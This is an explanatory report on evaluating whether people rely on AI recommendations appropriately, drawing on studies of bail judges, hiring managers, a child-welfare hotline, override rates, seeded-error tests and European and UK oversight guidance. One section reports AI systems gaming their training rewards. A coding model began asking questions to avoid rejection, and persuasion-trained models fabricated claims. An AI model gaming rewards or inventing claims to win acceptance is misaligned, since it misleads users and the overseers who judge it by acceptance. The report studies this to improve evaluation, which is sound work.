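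### Blame for following and blame for overriding

People may also follow the AI less because they don't want others to see them doing it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. For some freelancers, the evaluator saw only their accuracy, while for others the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

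| | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The freelancers whose AI use was visible followed the AI less, without becoming more selective, and made more mistakes. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task. Their caution had some basis, because when Almog later had freelancers rate each other, the raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people also used the AI less, and did worse, when only their image was at stake.

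Blame can also push people towards the AI. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see a predicted risk that a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation not to demand money for release when the defendant's risk was low or moderate. The method of predicting risk stayed the same, but judges made 30% to 40% more lenient decisions in cases just below the high-risk cut-off, after an adjustment for judges who might previously have ignored the predictions.

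A log would show judges agreeing with the algorithm more often, even though the algorithm gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the decision turns out badly. The data fit this explanation, but the study didn't measure what judges feared.

Increasing liability doesn't necessarily move usage in one direction. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which doctors are liable if using an AI leads to discrimination. As liability rises, they can go from using the AI too much to using it too little, and then back to using it too much. Overuse can return because strong liability can lead designers to make the AI perform equally well for all groups. Doctors then face less risk of liability when they use it, and they are still paid for doing so.

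### When the cost of an error changes the right decision

Higher stakes can make a lower acceptance rate appropriate. It follows from the model that Holstein and colleagues use that a person should accept the AI's answer if

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − cost of working it out / (gain from a right answer + loss from a wrong one)

In the earlier example, the person was right 85% of the time and took two minutes to work out an answer. A right answer gained ten minutes and a wrong one lost ten, so accepting the AI's answers made sense only if it was at least 75% accurate. If a wrong answer loses 90 minutes instead, the minimum rises to 83%. The sensible acceptance rate for an AI that is right 80% of the time would then drop from 100% to zero, although neither the AI nor the person had changed.

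Time pressure can also change the right decision. If a deadline makes those two minutes as valuable as four, the original minimum falls from 75% to 65%.

Almog's freelancers faced a different kind of disincentive, because the evaluator might penalise them for following the AI even when it was right. Following it less could make sense for them personally, but it made their work worse. Anyone assessing whether people rely on the AI appropriately should therefore count the consequences of wrong answers and the effort of checking, but not blame for following or overriding the AI as such. That blame may explain people's behaviour, but it doesn't make that behaviour a good way to do the task.

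### Comfort, habit and curiosity

People also use AI when it does little for them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. The participants used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%.

People used AI partly because they expected it to save time. In a second experiment, people predicted that AI would save them about 56 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without it, the saving was 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer. But people with AI reported less mental effort (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), so using it to avoid effort isn't necessarily a mistake, even when it takes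 a few seconds longer.

In a third experiment, the researchers had some people do their first two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. A free trial or a compulsory training session could therefore raise usage for a while, regardless of what it teaches people about the AI's reliability.

Curiosity should also raise usage of a new tool, but it will fade. An evaluator can report the first few weeks separately so that readers don't mistake early experimentation for reliance, or the later drop in usage for disappointment.

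### Updates, and AI trained to win acceptance

Usage rates from different months may be for different versions of a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the coding tool Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In one comparison, an update made responses about 10% faster, and users kept slightly more of the model's edits in their code. If a usage log omits the version number, researchers can't tell whether usage changed because the users changed, because the model did, or because users preferred faster responses.

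Cursor trains these models on what users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the scoring for its code suggestions. The model earns 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets zero if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

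0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The code's correctness affects the score only if it affects what the user does.

After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users still benefited because they saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

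A model can also learn to avoid rejection. At one point, Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't have shown them this.

Worse, a model may learn to make bad answers convincing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that small language models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs became more persuasive but also made up more claims. In one test against a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

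Training on people's choices doesn't always have this effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training on examples of persuasive writing made a model better at changing people's attitudes, but further training on preferences did not improve it more. The first study also rewarded belief directly, while a coding tool's users can often find out that the code is wrong by running it.

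People may prefer advice that isn't the most helpful to them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for judging information. The style people liked most didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and the one that improved it most ranked third in their preferences. A rise in acceptance after an update is therefore a reason to check the accuracy of a sample of the AI's output from before and after. If accuracy hasn't changed, the update may only have made the output more persuasive or better timed.

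Asking people for feedback on an AI can change what they think of it. Honeycutt and Nourani (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, report that people trusted a system less after giving it feedback on questions with a right answer, whether or not the system improved, but not after giving feedback on matters of opinion. Adding a button for reporting mistakes might therefore reduce usage, though the experiments measured attitudes rather than use.

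### Causes and checks

| Cause | Likely effect on the rate | Check | Does it change what is appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users leave | Raises acceptance | Follow everyone who started and count leavers as zero | No |
| Some people choose the tool more than others | Either direction | Assign access at random and look at the spread between people | Yes, if the AI helps some people more |
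| The mix of tasks changes | Either direction | Compare within each kind of task, then hold the mix constant | Yes, because the AI may be better at some tasks |
| The AI is on by default | Raises opt-in | Randomise the default for new users | No |
| One response takes less effort | Favours the easier response | Vary the effort and compare sound with flawed recommendations | Only as far as the effort is a real cost |
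| Heavy workload | Either direction | Compare quiet and busy periods | Yes, because checking costs more |
| Repeated advice | Often lowers acceptance | Compare early and late recommendations of equal quality | Usually not |
| Usage targets | Raise use | Look for clustering at the target and read a sample of queries | No |
| Spending caps | Lower use | Compare teams with and without a cap | Yes, if the AI costs more than it is worth |
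| Blame for following or overriding | Favours the response with less blame | Compare visible and private choices | No |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Higher cost lowers acceptance if people can do better alone | Compare cases with high and low stakes | Yes |
| Comfort, habit or curiosity | Raises use, sometimes only briefly | Measure time and effort saved, and report early weeks separately | Only as far as the benefit is real |
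| Product updates | Either direction | Record the version and assign versions at random | Yes, if reliability changed |
| Training on acceptances | Raises acceptance | Count suggestions withheld and judge accuracy independently | Only if accuracy changed |

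## Testing whether use follows reliability

Adjusting for workload, quotas and default settings makes a usage rate less misleading, but it doesn't show that people rely on the AI appropriately. Showing that requires testing whether the same person, on comparable tasks, follows the AI more where it is more reliable. The test has to compare each person with themselves because some people accept more of the AI's output in general, and it has to use comparable tasks because people may follow the AI more on tedious or unimportant work, however accurate the AI is.

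Evaluators can run this test in several ways. The easiest is to use existing records, and the most intrusive is to plant errors and see who notices. The evidence generally gets stronger as evaluators control more of what people see.

### Acceptance and accuracy across kinds of task

An evaluator can sort recommendations into kinds of task and check a sample of each kind against reference judgements. The question is then whether each person accepts more of the kinds that the AI gets right more often. In this invented example, two readers each see 300 recommendations on questions with two possible answers:

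| Kind of case | AI right | Each reader accepted | Wrong ones Reader E accepted | Wrong ones Reader F accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 of 100 | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Unusual | 70 of 100 | 70 | 0 | 21 |
| Rare | 50 of 100 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **210 of 300** | **210** | **0** | **55** |

Reader E gets all 300 answers right and Reader F gets only 190, although both have acceptance rates that look ideal because they exactly match the AI's accuracy on every kind of case. E accepts only right recommendations. F has learned how reliable the AI is on each kind of case but picks at random which recommendations to accept, and gets 20 fewer answers right than by accepting everything.

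Users who rely on an AI appropriately will usually accept its answers more often where it is more accurate, though this pattern alone doesn't show that their reliance is appropriate. If the AI is right far more often on routine cases than on rare ones, someone who accepts the same share of both must be rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. The exception is when the AI is more accurate than its users on every kind of case and they can't spot its mistakes, so they should never override it.

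Acceptance rates can also rise with the AI's accuracy when people aren't relying on it. Routine cases tend to be easy for both people and the AI, so a reader who works out every answer alone, and clicks "accept" when the AI agrees, will accept more often on routine cases. A department's combined rate will also rise with accuracy if it gives its routine cases to newcomers who accept everything, even though no individual is being selective. The evaluator should therefore calculate each person's rates separately.

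In real work, people may use an AI's suggestions only slightly more often when it is right, as Alibaba's customer service trial shows. At the end of each chat, the agent recorded the category of the customer's problem. Ni and colleagues found that agents used the AI's suggestions in 22.8% of chats where its diagnosis matched that category and 19.1% where it didn't.

The agent's own record isn't an independent check on the AI's diagnosis, though. An agent who adopted that diagnosis may have been more likely to record it, which would exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, the researchers inferred the AI's category from keywords and counted unclassifiable suggestions as mismatches, which may have made the gap look smaller.

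It is also unclear whether the best agents were more selective. The top fifth by earlier customer ratings used 19.7% of matching suggestions and 15.5% of the others, while the bottom fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%. Ni and colleagues call these gaps of about four and three percentage points similar. But in relative terms, top agents were 27% more likely to use a suggestion when it matched, while bottom agents were only 9% more likely.

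### Following people through a change in reliability

An update or a fault can change how reliable the AI is while the people and their work stay the same. The evaluator finds the date of the change, measures the AI's accuracy before and after it, and compares how the same people used the AI for the same kinds of task in each period. This assumes that nothing else affecting use changed at the same time, which is often untrue of updates because they also make the AI faster or change how its output looks. If a company releases the update to some teams earlier than others, the evaluator can compare those teams with the ones still waiting.

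When a fault makes a tool less reliable, the share of its errors that users catch is more informative than the share of its recommendations that they accept. Someone who checks every recommendation will accept fewer of them after the fault without changing how they work, and will still catch about the same share of errors. Someone who relies on the tool's reputation will accept the new errors until they learn that the tool has become worse.

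The best-known study of a real fault comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the child was to be removed from home or reported again. When the predicted risk of removal was very high, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, which made some of the scores wrong.

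De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families seem to have agreed, since they opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in that range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

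Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated overrated cases about as often as correctly scored cases with the same displayed score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can limit the damage from its errors, and that this is a reason not to fully automate such decisions. They suggest it helped that staff could still see the original records, which contained the correct information, and had learned to do the job without a score.

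The study is weaker evidence that reliance followed reliability. It compares wrong scores with right ones from the same period, rather than the same staff before and after the fault. Someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated more high-risk families than low-risk ones, and so would have seemed to catch its errors. When the tool arrived, the share of the highest-risk cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while their overall rate stayed at about 45%, so they didn't ignore the score completely. The most likely explanation is that they gave it some weight but kept using their own information. They may never have noticed the fault.

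"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced. That intended score could itself be inaccurate for a child.

A change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement allows a true before-and-after comparison, and the result is less encouraging. In 2017 the agency altered its risk-assessment tool so that it never recommended releasing anyone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that officers' releases then fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. When the tool recommended detention, officers followed it only slightly less often than before. That rate had little room to fall because officers had released so few people to begin with, so the halving of releases is more informative. Because the tool could no longer recommend release, it gave officers less information about who was safe to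 release, yet their decisions shifted toward detention along with its recommendations. They may have taken the change as a sign of what their agency wanted.

People can also follow an algorithm more when its reliability hasn't changed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and defendants' behavior changed little. The Kentucky judges whom Albright studied are another example. An evaluator should therefore measure how much acceptance drifts in months when the AI didn't change, and treat a change after an update as meaningful only if it is clearly larger than that drift.

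### Hiring managers who overruled a test

If people override the AI where it is weak, those who override more often should get results at least as good as those who seldom do. An evaluator can check this by comparing their outcomes if they handle similar cases. A specialist who gets the hardest patients, for example, may be right to override more and still have worse outcomes. The comparison is most convincing when cases are assigned almost at random.

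In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants. This exception rate averaged 22% across groups of applicants.

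The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker who left had stayed only 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so it contained useful information. But among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter.

A second comparison covered applicants whom managers had passed over but who got a job at the same place in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. If managers had been making exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

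The study did not randomly assign applicants to managers, so it relies on comparing managers who had similar applicants. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned the job down would look as if she had overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of willing green applicants.

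Managers in these jobs probably weren't accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, either. The researchers had a direct measure of output per hour for about a quarter of those hired. In that group, one standard deviation more exceptions went with 0.11 fewer units an hour, from an average of 8.4, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a job that depends on teamwork, a manager's impression from an interview might be worth much more.

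### Bail judges who got cases almost at random

Bail courts come closer to random assignment, because the judge on duty takes whoever has just been arrested. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended detaining or releasing each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

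Stricter judges release fewer people, so they tend to see less misconduct whether or not they are good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the judge had instead released the 80% that the algorithm rated as lowest risk.

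Some of those 80% had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers could estimate this because assignment was nearly random. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge had released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Without using the near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges being worse than the algorithm.

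The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it needed to be. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that estimate is imprecise. Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, slightly more than the estimated 14.7% if judges had released everybody.

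The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict their results in the second. But the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants with similar records, so a court that ranked its judges by override rate would have learned little about their skill. With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest relationship between override rate and skill.

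The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked more effectively. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

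The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so judges who depart from that aim, even with good intentions, would be failing at the job as the law defines it. Judges may still care about more than missed court dates and new arrests, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they looked at violent crime alone and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a preference for fairness over accuracy doesn't explain the poor results.

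These checks can cover only aims that leave some evidence in the records. They may miss, for example, that a judge released a defendant because she had a small child who depended on her, and the judge thought this was worth a higher risk of a missed hearing.

The objection is much stronger where the decision has several legitimate aims. The hotline staff in Allegheny County also had to consider how many investigations the county could afford and whether it had visited the family recently. If staff there who override more often do worse on one measured outcome, the evaluator can't conclude that their overrides were mistakes.

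### Giving people access at random

An evaluator who controls access to the AI can assign it at random instead of assuming that a rota was fair. Random assignment also lets the evaluator separate the effect of having access from the effect of choosing to use the AI. Ni and colleagues estimated both effects at Alibaba.

The small rise in customer ratings that came with access was 0.042 points. But access raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by only about 23 percentage points. If access affects ratings only through use, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of use itself:

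0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points

This is the estimated gain from using the assistant in every chat instead of none, for agents who used it because they had access. The calculation would be invalid if merely having the assistant on screen distracted agents or changed how they worked. As a check, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant change in their results.

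The group estimates seem to show that agents used the assistant more where it helped them more. The lowest-rated fifth used it in 39.3% of chats and gained an estimated 0.81 points from access, while the highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3% and lost an estimated 0.28 points.

This part of the study needs caution, though, because its estimates may partly reflect regression to the mean. Agents with the lowest ratings in one month have partly been unlucky, and most will do better the next month without any help, while agents with the highest ratings will tend to slip. The control group is meant to remove this effect, but in all five groups the estimate is within about 0.12 points of the raw change among agents with access. Those agents' average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98 in the lowest fifth and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 in the highest.

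The paper's tables list no separate time trend for each fifth of agents. If the statistical model has none, regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern, including the apparent harm to the best agents. Comparing agents with and without access within each fifth would show whether it does. Regression to the mean doesn't create the same problem for the overall effect of 0.042 points.

Even a sound estimate of this kind measures only whether people did better with the AI available. They could do better while accepting many of its mistakes, so the estimate is not a substitute for measuring what share of those mistakes they catch.

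### Hiding some recommendations

Randomising which recommendations people see tests more directly whether use follows reliability. In a random share of cases, the AI makes a recommendation but people don't see it. These cases show what people would have done without the recommendation, as in the Dane County bail trial and at Penda.

Suppose staff answer questions with two possible answers, and an evaluator checks which recommendations were right:

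| | Matched the AI when hidden | Matched the AI when shown | Disagreements that showing it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI was right** | 80% | 90% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| **AI was wrong** | 20% | 60% | 40 of 80 (50%) |

In an ordinary log, staff would appear to accept 90% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, so they would seem fairly selective. But all of that selectivity comes from what they already knew. When they would have disagreed with the AI, seeing its answer won them over half the time, whether it was right or wrong. (This assumes that seeing the AI's answer never pushes anyone away from it.)

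This method produces the same information as asking people for a first answer, without making them commit to one. It can understate the AI's influence if people learn from the recommendations they see and apply those lessons to cases without one. Staff may also take a missing recommendation as a sign that the AI found nothing wrong, so they should know that recommendations will sometimes be absent, and the screen should show when one is.

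Hiding a correct warning could also hurt someone. Hiding warnings is easiest to defend before a tool's launch, when nobody would have had them anyway. After launch, an evaluator could hide only some of the less serious recommendations.

### How many errors to plant

When real errors are rare, an evaluator can insert seeded errors and count how many people catch. The evaluator knows exactly which recommendations are wrong, so this part of the test needs no reference judgements. But a catch rate from a handful of seeded errors is almost useless. If people catch 80% of them, the uncertainty is:

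| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

About 100 seeded errors are enough for a useful estimate of a department's catch rate. Distinguishing a group with a true catch rate of 80% from one with 60% takes about 80 errors per group. Showing that a catch rate is above 95% takes at least 59 errors, and people have to catch all of them. Judging individuals is rarely practical, since few people could see 50 seeded errors without realising they were being tested.

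These figures treat every seeded error as independent, but errors that the same person sees are not. If each of ten people sees ten errors, and a fifth of the variation in catching them comes from differences between people, the effective sample is

100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 36

It is better to give a few errors to many people than many errors to a few.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false override rate, as with the tests of Clover and of Claude Code's permission requests. Calculating the false override rate requires some reference judgements on ordinary recommendations from the same people and period.

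Planting errors also raises the AI's error rate, and people may respond to the change. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, and an evaluator replaces 30 of the right ones with errors. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%. In Lijo's model of checking, the ideal worker would catch 58% of errors at the lower rate and 83% at the higher one. If staff noticed the change, the test would measure a catch rate that wouldn't last after the test ended. Spreading the planted errors over a year would avoid most of this problem, but the test would take longer.

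### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A high catch rate may only mean that the planted errors were easy to catch. Evaluators tend to plant obvious errors because they need to be sure that a competent person could spot them. An AI's real errors often occur on cases that are also hard for people.

Whether people catch an error also depends on the kind of error. The hotline staff could see the correct records that the faulty score had missed. They would have been much less likely to notice a faulty score if the records themselves had been false. A test made up only of wrong alerts also provides little evidence about whether people notice missing alerts.

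One remedy is to reuse mistakes that the AI has made before, with the identifying details changed. Another is to compare the catch rate for planted errors with an audit's estimate for real ones. The hospital manager's audit put her staff's catch rate for real errors between 45% and 71%. If the same staff caught 55 of 60 planted errors, or 92%, the planted errors would be too easy to catch, and the manager shouldn't report 92% as the protection that review provides.

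### Deceiving staff, and the risk to everyone else

A seeded error that nobody catches can harm a patient or a family who never agreed to take part. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of wrong scores in child welfare would not be ethically feasible, which is why an accidental fault was so useful to them. In a hospital, the software would have to intercept a seeded recommendation after the clinician accepted it and before anyone acted on it. Anthropic's permission test had such a barrier. If no barrier is possible, the test should use a simulation or old cases, though people may behave differently because nothing is at stake.

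The test also involves deceiving the staff. The usual compromise is to tell them in advance that some recommendations will be tests, without saying which, and to reveal each one straight after they respond. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. The warning may make people more careful. That may be worth having if the tests are permanent, as at airports, but it means a one-off test will probably overstate the usual catch rate.

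Staff will also adjust their behavior to how they think the results will be used. If a missed error can count against them, they have a reason to override anything doubtful, which raises both the catch rate and the false override rate. An evaluator who wants to know how people normally work should promise not to use individual results for discipline, and should give managers only group figures.

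## Using override and usage rates as oversight measures

An organisation can measure its override rate without planting errors or hiding recommendations. European regulators now advise tracking this rate as one sign that people check an AI's decisions instead of just signing them off.

### What regulators ask organisations to measure

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, issued detailed advice in May 2026. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* lists two possible performance indicators, override frequency and error detection rate. The second is the catch rate under another name. The EDPS also suggests that institutions:

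- record and analyse every override
- regularly insert anomalies, where this can't harm anyone, and measure how accurately and quickly staff respond
- audit a set share of decisions, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable ones
- periodically have staff decide cases without the system

An institution that did all this would have most of what it needs to judge reliance. It would mainly still need to measure the false override rate, which is how often users reject correct recommendations, because someone who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect error detection rate.

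A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the size of an audit. If a system makes 200 decisions a year, a 10% audit covers only 20 of them, and finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate as high as 14%. If a system makes 50,000 decisions a year, the same audit covers 5,000, and finding no errors would rule out an error rate above about 0.06%.

The EDPS describes the checklist as an aid to self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance, and sets no target for override frequency. It warns that a system is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and that nobody should put it into use until its risks are under control. Treating frequent overrides as a sign of a deficient system makes sense if people are correcting real errors, but not if they are rejecting sound advice.

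The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats reviewers' frequent agreement with an AI as a reason to look further. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* calls analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output a key part of monitoring risk. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated, though frequent agreement alone isn't enough. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log the reason for each override and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

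UK law has changed since the ICO wrote its advice on routine agreement. Since 5 February 2026, the law has been more permissive about solely automated decisions with significant effects. It relies on safeguards instead of a general ban with narrow exceptions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules from 31 March to 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

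The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives no override rate either. Under the draft, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome must consider the relevant information before each decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people would get a decision that nobody had reviewed.

That requirement limits the earlier argument that it can be sensible not to check a very reliable AI. A bank might save money by approving its AI's loan refusals without reading them, but under the draft those refusals would count as solely automated decisions. The bank would have to apply the legal safeguards, which include letting applicants contest the result.

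The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't set an override or usage rate. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in eight listed areas. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight duties stay the same for the eight areas. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mostly provided more time.

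### When rare overrides look like rubber-stamping

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from its March 2026 findings on recruitment, gives an example of largely nominal oversight. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager made the final choice. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

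An overall override rate could easily miss that a manager accepts some of an AI tool's ratings with almost no review. Suppose the tool rates 200 of 1,000 applicants green and 800 red. The manager reads the green applications and turns down 50, then rejects every red one after a glance. The overall override rate is 5%, which might suggest some independent judgement, but the rate is 25% for the greens and zero for the reds.

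The ICO based its conclusion on what managers looked at, so a log of which applications they opened would be more useful here than the override rate. Employers' own descriptions are weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and the employers in the recruitment study also thought people were making the decisions.

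Police have been accused of rubber-stamping because they frequently agreed with an automated tool. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions.

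Critics have drawn a similar conclusion about two Spanish systems, VioGén and RisCanvi, because officials seldom changed the systems' scores. VioGén helps police estimate how likely a woman who has reported partner violence is to be attacked again. RisCanvi helps prison staff in Catalonia estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

Presuming that decisions are automated is a reasonable precaution, but frequent agreement with a tool doesn't prove bias toward it. Officials may reach the same conclusion independently, as the Dane County bail judge often did. In VioGén and RisCanvi, staff answer the questions that the software uses to calculate the score. An officer who thinks a score is too low could change an answer, and a count of changed scores might not include this correction. An officer who answered carefully may have little reason to disagree with the result.

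To support the charge of rubber-stamping, a critic would need cases where the score was wrong and the officer had information showing this. If officers kept those scores about as often as correct ones, they probably weren't using that information. It would also help to know what officers would have decided without a score, how long they had for each case, and whether they risked blame for changing a score.

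Wrong scores are hard to identify, though, because chance and police protection both affect whether another attack happens. For the same reason, defenders of these systems can't cite rare overrides as proof that the scores are accurate.

### Using a threshold to trigger a review

The best argument for a threshold is that software can check the override rate every month, while an audit takes many hours of expert time. A rate that is near zero or falling steadily may mean that staff have stopped reading recommendations, that they have too many to read, or even that the override button is broken.

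The manager whose staff overrode 5% of recommendations can use her audit to set a threshold for review. Her department handles about 833 recommendations a month, so she would expect about 42 overrides. If staff began to catch only 30% of errors instead of 58%, she would expect about 25. If she ordered a review whenever the monthly total fell below 30, chance alone would trigger one in about 2% of months when staff still caught 58% of errors, and the rule would flag about 80% of months when they caught only 30%.

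However, overrides would also fall to about 25 if the tool's error rate had halved and staff were as careful as before. The manager should therefore respond to the alarm by checking a new sample of accepted recommendations, not by reprimanding staff.

The alarm can also fail to go off when oversight gets much worse. If the tool's error rate doubled while the catch rate halved, the override rate would still be about 5%, but staff would miss about 970 errors a year instead of 285. The manager needs some random audits even when the rate looks normal.

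A general standard for all products is harder to defend, because the right override rate depends on how good the recommendations are. In *Measuring What Matters*, a framework for evaluating AI that helps people find homes, Nkoom (2026) argues that "a healthy product shows meaningful overrides". Nkoom also treats high acceptance combined with little reading of the AI's explanations as the most reliable quantitative sign of misplaced trust. But buyers may skip the explanation because they plan to visit the house, which is a better check. Nkoom also suggests comparing acceptance with how well homes matched buyers' needs after a viewing, which is more useful because it adds evidence about the quality of the recommendations.

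Thresholds do more damage when they become targets. If the manager demanded an override rate of at least 8%, staff could reach it by rejecting 300 more correct recommendations a year. This would look like closer scrutiny, but they would still miss the same 285 errors. A maximum rate would encourage people to approve doubtful recommendations to stay under the limit. The EDPS's warning about frequent intervention could have this effect if managers treated it as a maximum. Penda's use of individual rates as incentives made it similarly unclear whether clinicians were fixing problems or clearing alerts.

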